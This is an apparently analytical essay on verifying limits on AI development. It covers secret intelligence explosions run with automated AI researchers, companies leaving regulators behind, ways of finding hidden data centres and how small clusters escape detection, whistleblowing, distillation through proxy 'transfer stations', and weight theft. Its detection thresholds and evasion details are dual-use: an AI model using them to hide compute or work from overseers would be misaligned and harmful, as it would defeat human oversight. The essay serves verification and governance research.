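*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could hide a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The company might want secrecy because it fears that its government would shut the project down or take it over, or that rivals would speed up in response. But secrecy could make it harder to attract the customers and investors it needs to pay for the work. It could also make hiring harder, since a well-known product helps attract good people, and any of the people it hires could leak.

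Automated research would reduce some of these difficulties. AI workers cannot resign or talk to journalists, and the company can record everything they do and erase their memories. A small group of senior researchers might direct thousands of them, while the company sold weaker models to raise money. The essay describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible. A commenter replied that the evidence so far favours openness, since AI companies have found it profitable to release good models. That would be less reassuring under a ban, because releasing a model would be illegal or would attract inspectors.

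### Have AI developers actually moved?

There is little evidence that AI developers relocate because of regulation. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses the term "regulatory flight" for organisations that choose not to develop technology in places with stricter rules, but there are few good counts of how often this happens. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) concluded that no reliable tools exist for tracking startup relocation between countries.

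The bank's study used 71 interviews with founders and executives, mainly from companies that had moved all or part of their business out of the European Union. The main reason for moving was access to markets and funding, though many also wanted more flexible regulation. All the companies interviewed kept their technical and research work in the EU. The bank did not set out to study companies that stayed, so its interviews cannot show how much regulation raises the chance of moving.

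*New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 3.3–4.3% of venture-backed European startups relocate, and that 97% of those keep some operations at home. By these figures, about one startup in a thousand leaves completely, whatever the reason.

Some advocates of lighter rules give much higher figures. Erixon (2026), in *Europe's AI overregulation*, counted 74 AI companies that had left Europe because of the AI Act, and says an acquaintance in the German technology industry later found 136. He says these companies moved everything, but gives no list or method that others could check. In a survey covered by ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, 24% of respondents had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. This figure combines actual moves with moves under consideration,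 and considering a move takes much less commitment. Some individual companies do blame regulation for leaving. For example, IO+'s *European tech exodus* reports that the Dutch company Bird blamed overregulation when it announced a move to the United States in 2025, but Bird makes communication software for businesses, not frontier AI.

Developers more often change or delay their products. In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, mostly because of data-protection law. GovAI found no strong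 evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and were not yet enforceable.

None of this evidence comes from an actual ban. European rules restrict how companies collect data and sell models but do not forbid frontier training. The closest cases come from the US-China rivalry. Manus moved to Singapore partly to avoid American investment limits. Chinese developers responded to chip controls by renting chips abroad, which suggests a company may move its computing long before it moves its headquarters.

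A frontier company would find it much harder to leave the United States altogether. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a departing company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. The president could block the chips under export-control law and freeze the necessary payments under emergency powers, without asking Congress. Banks and cloud companies that helped would risk punishment, and the government could press chipmakers not to supply replacements. Responding to the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that Washington had been lenient about chip exports. The author accepted this as weak evidence, but replied that chip sales earn money for American companies, whereas a departing AI developer would take its profits elsewhere.

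Smaller countries have less power to keep a company. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that, because Britain's market is limited, companies could leave to avoid its regulations. Other governments may also try to attract unhappy developers. After Anthropic's dispute with the US government, some Europeans suggested that the company might move to Canada or Europe. *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* dismisses a quick move, but argues that other democracies could still offer frontier developers better conditions and gain some influence over them.

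If the United States joined a bloc, its largest AI companies would therefore find it very hard to move openly. Their employees could more easily move to a non-member country and start again, but they would have to leave most of the chips behind.

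## Could a secret AI project be found?

A hidden project needs chips, a building, a lot of electricity, and people who know what it is for. Investigators can look for any of these, but the methods differ in how small a project they can find and in whose help they need:

| Method | What investigators can learn | Smallest project they are likely to find | Whose help they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought chips, and how many | Depends on the records, but large purchases are easiest | Chipmakers, server makers and resellers |
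| Satellite images | Where there are buildings with data-centre cooling and power equipment | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones, some with infrared cameras | Finer detail, and whether a building is giving off heat | About the same | Whoever controls the airspace |
| Electricity records | Which customers draw a large, steady load | About 10,000 H100-equivalents, though some factories look similar | Power companies |
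| Suppliers and permits | Who is ordering generators, cooling equipment and construction | Mostly large sites | Suppliers and local authorities |
| Hiring | Whether AI engineers are leaving for obscure employers | A team of several people | Employers and governments |
| Intelligence | Plans, messages and secret purchases | Any size, but success is unpredictable | Nobody's officially, though often an informant's |
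| Whistleblowers | What the work is for | Any size, but more staff means more chances | An insider with a safe way to report |

Most of these methods can only locate chips or a building. To find out what the chips are doing, investigators usually need an insider, intercepted messages or an inspection.

### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Sales records give a rough limit on how much computing power could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could identify the owners of many of the rest. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

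The 20.2 million figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. A hidden cluster of a million H100-equivalents would therefore have more than half the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. No known project has secretly gathered anything close to that many chips. The missing million probably belong to many owners, and some are presumably among the chips smuggled into China.

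Most of the owners Epoch AI hasn't named probably aren't hiding. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, national laboratories, and businesses that run their own models. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data centres, enough for roughly 650,000 H100s.

The figure of a million is also a weak limit because it is the difference between two large estimates, so a small error in either would change it a lot. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold above and below the central estimate, and an error of only 10% in the total would add or remove 2 million chips. The figure also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it tripled again and the same 5% were unaccounted for, the limit would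 rise to 3 million.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell investigators where it is or what it is computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because several small data centres can train one model together. If a bloc of countries could track every new chip from the factory onwards, a hidden project could use only chips made before the tracking began. Those chips would gradually wear out, so the search would get easier each year. But the tracking would need every major chipmaker to cooperate, including Chinese ones.

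### Searching for buildings

Using public information, Epoch AI had identified facilities containing 15% of the world's frontier chips when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their paper. By 3 December 2026, it had located about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, according to its *Methodology*.

To find AI data centers, Epoch AI's researchers usually start with news reports and company announcements, then search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. Local permits often help, because diesel generators pollute the air and an air-quality permit may list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a site is already running. Most of the sites are in the United States, where many permits are online. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts.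 Nearly all the sites it has found are ordinary commercial projects with little reason to hide, so a search for secret ones would be much less successful.

Satellite images are cheap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing a country the size of Spain once would cost less than $8 million. The images can also expose false claims. In case studies of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, company announcements did not always match the activity at the sites. But a photograph of a roof can't show how many chips are under it, and smaller data centres may occupy ordinary buildings in a city.

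Cooling equipment is the main reason a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out. Such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but typically needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling for a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket.

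The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The last column gives the time each site would need, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in their draft agreement.

| H100-equivalents | Power | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
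|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Difficult to conceal, but investigators can't be fully confident that none exists | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it, mainly by satellite | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Much harder, because many ordinary buildings look similar | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive outside | 4 months |

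A site with 100,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. It could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months at the speed assumed in the table, or in five and a half months at 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak. Searching for buildings therefore works best against a project that is trying to catch up with the frontier quickly. A patient project that only aims to exceed the draft's limit would be hard to find this way. As training takes less compute, more of the dangerous projects will be small.

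The boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten took it from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government that tries hard might hide a larger one.

Electricity records can narrow the search because AI chips run day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less power after closing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses draw a similar amount. A large, constant load could also come from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. A foreign power company would also have to share its records, which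 is unlikely if its government is running the project.

### Suppliers, job changes and spies

Suppliers can know things about a data centre that a photograph can't show. A data centre needs specialised equipment besides chips, and someone has to deliver, install and repair it. Baker and colleagues list the staff of suppliers, construction firms and maintenance companies among the people who might know about a hidden site. Evidence from these workers is most useful when investigators can combine it. An order for cooling equipment means little by itself, but it becomes suspicious if the buyer has no obvious use for it and has just hired several AI engineers.

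Intelligence agencies don't need the target's permission, and they can look for people and payments as well as buildings. Scher suggests that they begin by identifying people and organisations likely to do forbidden research. Agencies could also run sting operations, posing as a secret project to catch researchers willing to join it or owners willing to rent chips to it.

An international inspectorate would probably depend on national intelligence agencies for much of its information about secret projects. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from member states' intelligence services. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a division that would receive information from every member, while the United States and China continued to check on each other independently. However, an agency may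 refuse to share its best evidence because doing so could expose a source. Other governments would then have to decide whether to trust a rival's claims without seeing that evidence.

### Will an insider talk?

If each insider independently has a probability q of disclosing the project in a year, the probability that at least one of n insiders does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the project, the chance that it is exposed within a year is about 18% for a team of 200 and 63% for a team of 1,000. A team of 200 would reach 63% after five years. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, which would give yearly probabilities of 25% and 41%. Those lists leave out many people who would know something, such as the staff who built and maintained the data centres.

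The 0.1% yearly chance that an insider talks is only an assumption, and insiders don't decide independently. They work under the same security officers, may share a belief in the project, and know what happened to the last person who talked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a project is so well controlled that nobody will ever talk, and that otherwise each insider has a 0.2% chance of talking each year. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that a project with 1,000 people is disclosed within a year falls from 63% to 43%, and adding staff could never raise it above 50%.

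The number of insiders is also uncertain. A government can divide the work so that most employees never learn its purpose, and it can choose a small team for loyalty and watch them closely. But one disclosure may encourage others, and dividing the work makes it harder for researchers to help each other.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines real whistleblowers. At least 90% were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. Organisations retaliated against 57–67% of them, and four of the 30 received death threats. At least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but half of them initially told someone inside the organisation. Continuing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years.

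Three years would be far too long for a bloc trying to stop a training run. The true figure for secret projects could be higher, because Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, which leaves out people who stayed silent or whose reports had no effect.

Rewards for whistleblowers would help most with staff who can reach the outside world. If the offender is a foreign government that will never pay a fine, there is no penalty to share with them, so a bloc would need a separate fund for their rewards.

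Baker and colleagues propose a way to protect staff under surveillance. A state in the agreement would regularly send employees to a building the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Inspectors could also show employees the relevant parts of their employer's declarations and ask whether they matched what the employees knew. This looks useful for declared companies, but a secret site would not send its staff, so inspectors would have to hear about it from someone who also had contact with declared companies.

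An AI office would also need enough staff to read the reports it receives. The American securities regulator received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, though a tip without an award isn't necessarily false. Beri and Baker report complaints that the regulator's whistleblower office, with only 30–50 employees, is far too small to sort the tips. That is about 500 to 830 tips per employee. An AI office with the same problem could overlook the crucial report until the model had finished training.

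### Three secret weapons programmes

Past weapons programmes give some idea of how long governments and traffickers can keep a large technical project secret:

| Programme | Time before exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons under Biopreparat | About 16 years, 1973–1989 | A senior scientist defected |
| Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz | About two years, from around 2000 to August 2002 | An exiled opposition group announced it, and foreign intelligence services probably already knew |
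| A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales network | About 16 years, from around 1987 to 2003 | American and British intelligence penetrated it, then had a shipment seized |

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons but created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation, to keep developing them. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1994 he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

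Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at its height. If its workforce averaged 20,000 over the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, and 0.1% of employees had disclosed the programme each year, there would have been about 320 disclosures. Western governments had picked up fragments, but no insider before Pasechnik had given them a clear account of the whole programme. Many employees didn't know its real purpose and very few could travel, so this is close to the worst case for a bloc that relies on whistleblowers.

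Natanz was much easier to expose than a secret AI project would be, because Iran had to build a large plant with underground halls. Even so, the public learned about it from exiles, and analysts published satellite images only months later. Inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003. Later that year, they found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop even though Iran had renovated it. Chips leave no comparable residue, so inspectors who arrive after an AI training run might have to rely on stored files, power records and interviews.

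Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network had parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai, a supply chain similar to those used to smuggle chips. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by about 2000 but kept watching to learn more. They acted in October 2003, when they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Waiting helped them uncover more of the network, but it also gave Khan time to make more sales.

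These programmes may make secrecy look harder than it is, because any that are still hidden can't be included. They also needed rare materials or large specialised plants, while an AI project can use chips that companies already sell for harmless work. However, it needs far more of those chips than a small laboratory would.

### From suspicion to proof

A satellite image or an unexplained purchase can justify suspicion, but it doesn't prove that anyone has broken an AI agreement. To prove that, investigators would usually have to show that the chips were doing forbidden work. A government could then demand that the work stop, impose sanctions or, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, attack the site as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends at detection and doesn't cover what happens next.

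False alarms are a serious problem because very few suspicious buildings will contain a secret data centre. Suppose analysts check 100,000 industrial buildings, five of which contain one. Their method finds 90% of the secret data centres and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. They would flag about 1,000 ordinary buildings along with four or five secret data centres. If they then checked every flagged building with an independent method of the same accuracy, about ten ordinary buildings and four secret data centres would remain. A building flagged by both methods would still have only a 29% chance of containing a secret data centre.

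Even careful analysts make large mistakes. Epoch AI once estimated that a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin could use 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of its size. The analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed and corrected the error, but a government in a crisis might have less time to check and stronger reasons to believe an alarming estimate.

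How sure a bloc needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that the site is guilty, B the benefit of acting against a guilty site, and C the cost of acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose B is 100. If the harm from an unnecessary inspection is 1, the bloc should inspect whenever p is above about 1%. If the harm from bombing an innocent site is 900, p would have to exceed 90% to justify an attack. The 29% in the example would easily justify an inspection but is far too low to justify an attack.

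Both kinds of mistake have happened. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but inspectors who visited in 1999 found empty tunnels. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after wrongly concluding that it had stocks of banned weapons. Scher cites a 2004 British review of intelligence on banned weapons as a model for finding secret AI projects. The review describes the penetration of Khan's network as a success, but its main subject was the failure in Iraq, where the same methods were used and several important human sources proved unreliable.

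Inspections can resolve many false alarms, provided the suspected state lets inspectors in. An innocent state may refuse because the site holds military secrets, and a guilty one may give the same reason. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a violation when a state doesn't cooperate, as nuclear inspectors can. That would give innocent states a strong reason to admit inspectors, but a rival could then make accusations just to see inside the site.

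The response would have to be much faster than in the nuclear cases. The United Nations Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's enrichment programme in December 2006, more than four years after the exiles revealed Natanz. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and inspectors who arrived later might find the chips but not every copy of the weights. Members would therefore need to agree in advance on how much evidence justifies an inspection, how many days a state has to allow it, and what happens if it refuses.

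## Do flows of information undo the restrictions?

Inspectors can learn about a dangerous training method from a research paper, but so can a developer the bloc has denied chips. Most channels that could expose a forbidden project could also help it. The balance between these effects varies widely among papers, model weights, answers from a running model, stolen files and conversations between researchers.

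### Published papers

Chinese researchers have revealed a lot about their methods by publishing them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These show that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use.

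In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them, and making 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model. An inspector would learn from the paper which American model the researchers had used and how much data they needed, and a small team elsewhere would learn that a few thousand well-chosen answers are worth collecting.

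Papers help most when a developer already has engineers who can fill in the missing details. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on efficient distributed training, which would be especially useful to a project with scattered chips. But regulators need such papers too, because if nobody published better methods, officials might not realise that their compute limit had become too high.

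A sudden stop in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that this suggested secret work on a bomb. Silence is a weaker clue in AI, because companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

### Released weights

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, which takes just over two hours to download at 1 gigabit per second. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half. If testers found a dangerous ability the day after a release, the hosting website could remove the files, but not the copies people had already downloaded. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to intervene if a developer had shared the weights with only a few people. Even then, they would struggle to verify that nobody had made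 another copy.

Open weights help regulators learn about a model's dangers. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, argues that testing a model for dangers takes far less computing power than training it. Open weights therefore let many more institutions look for faults and reproduce each other's results, but they also give the model to anyone who wants to misuse it. Regulators could get most of the same knowledge by testing the model before its release, if the developer cooperated.

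### Opposite moves in Washington and Beijing

Morrison Foerster report that the United States formally repealed its unenforced export category for model weights in November 2026. China had moved the other way a month earlier, when its government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The proposal contains 14 bans and 26 restrictions (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). Chan reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for uses such as defence (*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). The ministry's stated aims include preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

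Other powerful models would need a licence. 玉渊谭天 lists three of the criteria for identifying them: more than 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the parameter threshold.

The difference between the two countries is smaller than it looks, because the Chinese draft does little to stop open release. It exempts technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. A Chinese company might therefore face a closer review for licensing a model to one foreign customer than for releasing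 it openly. These rules may suit a government that wants its models to spread, but they would be a poor way to contain a dangerous model.

The registration requirement already applies and will continue until the final list takes effect. Exporters must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. They must also register a change that puts Chinese technology under foreign control, as Meta's purchase of Manus did. This gives Beijing a record of who is acquiring the technology. A bloc could keep a similar register without publishing any of it.

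### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model, selects the best answers and trains a "student" model on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this lets developers reuse the result of one expensive query many times. The student can learn particular skills, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. For example, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to help teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

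This training can take very little compute. If the 10,750 examples in the 2024 paper averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they contained 21.5 million tokens. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on them once would take

6 × 72 billion × 21.5 million ≈ 9 × 10^18 FLOP

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could do this in about ten minutes. But Alibaba had already trained the underlying model on about 18 trillion tokens, which would take the same 16 chips more than 15 years.

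Distillation is therefore a cheap way to add skills to a model that someone else has paid to train, but a developer still needs a lot of compute to train a new base model, run experiments or serve many customers. AsiaOne reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

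### The American accusation

On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The companies allegedly used shared subscriptions and proxy services known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when an American provider blocked one. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortened development times.

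China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At talks in Chengdu that month, according to an American official, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

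The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies' account has some weaknesses. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of its models. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to use.

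The quantity of data is also inconclusive. Billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions that developers use to train a large model, but a good worked solution can be far more useful than an ordinary web page. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, which counts somewhat against the American view, though Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier.

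A fair test would train the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, and compare the results. Only the developers could easily do this, and a company that found a large effect would have little reason to publish it.

### Watching the customers

Distillation gives regulators an unusual advantage because the developer has to keep contacting the company whose model it wants to copy. The NSA, CISA and FBI were able to list the teacher models and many of the skills that each Chinese company supposedly wanted. They advise American companies to look for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and to share what they find.

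Sharing records matters because a large campaign can look harmless to any one provider. If a developer spreads 10 million requests over 10,000 accounts and 100 days, each account makes only ten requests a day. The pattern may appear only when several companies combine their records.

A provider that blocks these accounts stops the immediate copying but can no longer monitor the developer, which may return through a proxy. The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. This would make the data less useful without alerting them, but a customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and might never know why.

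Distillation is also a problem for O'Keefe's chip club. The club could end a rule-breaking country's online access to its models, but it could not take back the answers the country had already saved for training.

### Stolen weights and private conversations

A thief who copies a model's weights gets much more than a distiller does. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes copying weights as trivial for someone with unrestricted access to the files. It also explains five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable state hacking organisations, which may have more than 1,000 staff. People inside the project are the most likely source of a leak, but Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, points out that most of them don't need direct access to the weights. The strictest rules could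 therefore apply to small groups.

A company can also slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves its building. At 1 megabit per second, copying 1 terabyte would take about 93 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The thief could shorten this by compressing the weights, and Barnett cites research on that method.

If nobody detects the theft, regulators are unlikely to discover it another way, because the thief doesn't need a large training run and can use the model with only a few chips. But the thief doesn't get the team that built the model, so improving it may be much harder. A bloc could at least require companies to report suspected thefts, which they may otherwise prefer to keep quiet.

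Conversations can pass on knowledge that files leave out. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research "taste", the ability to recognise a promising problem, which doctoral students pick up partly from their advisers' reactions. A spy can't easily copy that. But a former colleague could save a team months by mentioning that an approach had failed on a large model. Regulators can benefit from the same conversations if researchers hear who is hiring secretly or who has stopped discussing their work.

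Excluding people to prevent such leaks can backfire. The United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen during the Cold War on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missile systems for China.

Governments can talk to each other with less risk of spreading methods. Chan reports progress on a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Barnett suggests that they also share the locations of major data centres and information about what their AI systems can do. Knowing a data centre's location does not help a rival train a model, though a rival that hears of a new ability learns that it is possible.

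### How much time did Soviet spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the employees of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, but they had given the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design for a plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied.

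The historian David Holloway estimates that without spying, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he accepts that the data "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway's view, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but notes that his estimate seems to be a subjective guess.

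Spying can reduce uncertainty about how long research will take, even when it doesn't shorten the average time. Suppose a team has four possible methods, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. Trying them in random order takes 7.5 months on average and 12 months at worst. A spy who identifies the right one reduces both figures to three months, saving 4.5 months on average and nine months in the worst case. If the team then spends 4.5 months checking the spy's information, it saves no time on average but still avoids the risk of a much longer delay.

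Neither historian credits spying with making the Soviet programme possible. Holloway stresses that the country could use the information because it already had excellent physicists and competent engineers. The same information would have been far less useful to a country without such people.

Soviet spies stole a design for a plutonium bomb, which weakened a control on materials. The Western allies had tried to corner the world's high-quality uranium ore, making it harder for the Soviet Union to build the simplest kind of uranium bomb. But the Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, which the stolen design could use. A leaked training method could similarly make a developer's weaker or scattered chips much more useful.

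A leak of model weights is more serious than a leak of a bomb design. After obtaining the design, the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium, whereas someone who copies a file of weights gets the result of the whole training run. China can train strong models itself, so distillation and leaked methods probably save it time and money. Released weights can give a small state with a few chips and no experienced team a capability it could not have developed alone, though it would still struggle to build the next model.

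Open publication helped the Soviet Union as well. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. It omitted important details, but Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems and an introduction for thousands of engineers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had worried mainly about the most advanced technical secrets. His critics thought even the general outline would save a rival time, and Gordin judges the critics more right than wrong.

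### Does openness expose more than it spreads?

Open information helps a bloc stop a hidden project only if it speeds up the search by more than it speeds up the project. Suppose a project would take 36 months without published methods, and investigators would find it after 30. If publication shortened the project to 24 months and the search to 18, the bloc would still have six months to act. If publication shortened the search only to 26 months, the project would finish two months before investigators found it.

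The table compares open and closed flows on both sides of this trade-off. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above.

| Flow | What regulators learn | What a denied developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | What openly declared projects are doing, and how efficient training has become | A lot, if it has skilled staff and some chips |
| Papers kept secret | Little, apart from a possible clue in the silence | Little, until someone leaks or rediscovers the method |
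| Open weights | What the model can do, but not who is using it | A working model, permanently |
| Private weights | Only what the developer discloses or inspectors find | Nothing, unless someone leaks or steals them |
| Online access to a model | Which accounts are sending suspicious requests | Selected skills, through distillation |
| Online access cut off | Much less about foreign developers | Little, except through proxies and saved answers |
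| Free conversation | Rumours and early warnings | Tacit knowledge, including which ideas failed |
| Restricted conversation | Fewer warnings | Much less tacit knowledge |
| Undetected theft | Nothing | Up to a complete model |
| Confidential reports to inspectors | A lot about developers that report honestly | Little, unless the reports leak |

The claim that secrecy protects a bloc's lead is most convincing for model weights, because no improvement in detection is likely to make up for giving a hidden project a finished model. Secrecy about methods is less reliable because other researchers may discover them independently, though even a two-year delay could be valuable.

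Secrecy can also reduce outside scrutiny. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release, which raised fears in the British government about American AI protectionism. A reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* pointed out that, without information about its rivals, a leader can't know it is ahead, so it may assume they are level and spend less on safety.

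A longer lead also may not always make a race safer. In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a small lead is dangerous when competitors know about each other's progress, because they neglect safety to win. But in a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a competitor far behind a hostile leader may take extreme risks because it has no other chance of winning. In any case, a bloc that has halted its own training has less of a lead to protect, though it still has good reason to protect the weights it already holds.

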